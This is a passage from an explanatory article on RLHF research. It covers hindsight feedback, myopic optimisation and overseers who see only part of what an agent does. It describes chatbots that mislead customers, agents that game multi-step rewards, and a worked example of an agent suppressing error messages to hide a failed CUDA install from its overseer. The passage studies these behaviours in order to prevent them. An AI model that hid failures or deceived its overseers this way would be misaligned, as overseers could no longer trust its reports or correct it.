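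Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots, built on Llama 3 8B, with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally on a five-point scale, 3.74 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. After people learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second, and the regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchases, were 64 and 23 per cent.

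In newer work, a model rather than a customer judges with hindsight. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a method in which a "hindsight teacher" reassesses an agent's recorded action using the feedback that followed, and the agent learns to match the teacher's probabilities. As in the drug case, such a teacher has to consider how bad the failures were as well as how often they happened.

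### Do the two findings conflict?

The experimental results are compatible because the agents cheated in different ways. Liang and colleagues' chatbot changed what the customer expected, so waiting for the consequences exposed the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues' agents used one action to gain an undeserved reward for a later one, so taking the later reward into account encouraged the cheating.

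The two experiments also differ in whether the measured result was the one people wanted. The customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and hindsight showed whether they had got one. In the loan experiment, the reward favoured decisions that used nationality, which the designers didn't want, so more information about that reward could only help the agent do the wrong thing.

Liang and colleagues want feedback to depend on consequences, which Farquhar and colleagues oppose. The MONA paper discusses RLHS and argues that, for future systems with superhuman abilities, it will be safer to base feedback on foresight and find other ways to stop agents from misleading their overseers in a single step.

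For the patch agent, the company should use whichever is harder to corrupt, hindsight or a forecast. If the agent writes persuasive reports but can't alter the servers' records, the company should use hindsight. If the agent controls the alarms and the records, a forecast is safer, as long as the overseer checks the agent's claims about each patch. Both teams used models that are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

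### Overseers who see only part of what happened

Hindsight helps only with the consequences that the overseer sees. A year before these two papers, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had analysed RLHF with overseers who see only part of what an agent does. Let s be what happened, G(s) its true value and O(s) the part that the overseer sees. B(s′ | O(s)) is the overseer's credence, after seeing that part, that s′ is what happened. To the overseer, s then appears to be worth

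G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′).

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the overseer, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. The agent therefore learns to do what the overseer believes is best, given what they can see.

They also prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the optimal policy and leads the overseer to overestimate its value more. In overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value so that the overseer will underestimate it less.

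In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Installing the driver adds 1 to the total and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, leaving −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose the overseer dislikes this and counts a hidden failure as 1 worse, for a total of −5.

If the agent hides a failure, the log mentions only the driver. The overseer can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after installing the driver, which would be worth 1. If the overseer's credence in a hidden failure is p, the log appears to be worth

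(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p.

The apparent value of hiding the failure is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/6. At p = 0.5, hiding the failure raises the apparent value from −4 to −2 but lowers the true value from −4 to −5. Under a common model of human choice at its standard setting, the overseer then prefers the run with the hidden error with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent of the time. If the extra penalty for hiding a failure is r instead of 1, hiding raises the apparent value when p is below 5/(5 + r). In simulated training, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly this threshold.

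Too much suspicion can also distort training. In another example, a program normally installs without printing anything. An overseer who doubts that a silent installation took place will reward the agent for producing a long log, even though the overseer would rather not read one.

The problem would disappear if the overseer knew the agent's policy exactly and updated perfectly, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. If the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid its failures, this overseer would know that, and would be certain of a hidden failure after seeing only the driver message. The overseer would then value the log at −5, and the agent would do better to show the error.

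They also tried building the overseer's beliefs into the learning method. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The method can fail even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the overseer's feedback can't show which the overseer prefers.

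Later work extends the same concern to conversations and language-model agents. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with human judgments. "Belief misalignment", which measures the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth, matched those judgments best, with a correlation of 0.788. The correlation for a count of false statements was only 0.609, so a developer who penalized only false statements would miss some of what people consider deceptive.

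*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on Lang and colleagues' analysis by treating training as a game between an agent and a monitor that sees only part of the evidence. It argues that asking models to report their own faults works only if the models recognize those faults and admit them, and that a fixed monitor remains vulnerable to more sophisticated deception. In the CUDA example, an overseer whose suspicion stays fixed at 0.5 will go on rewarding hidden failures, however often the agent hides them.
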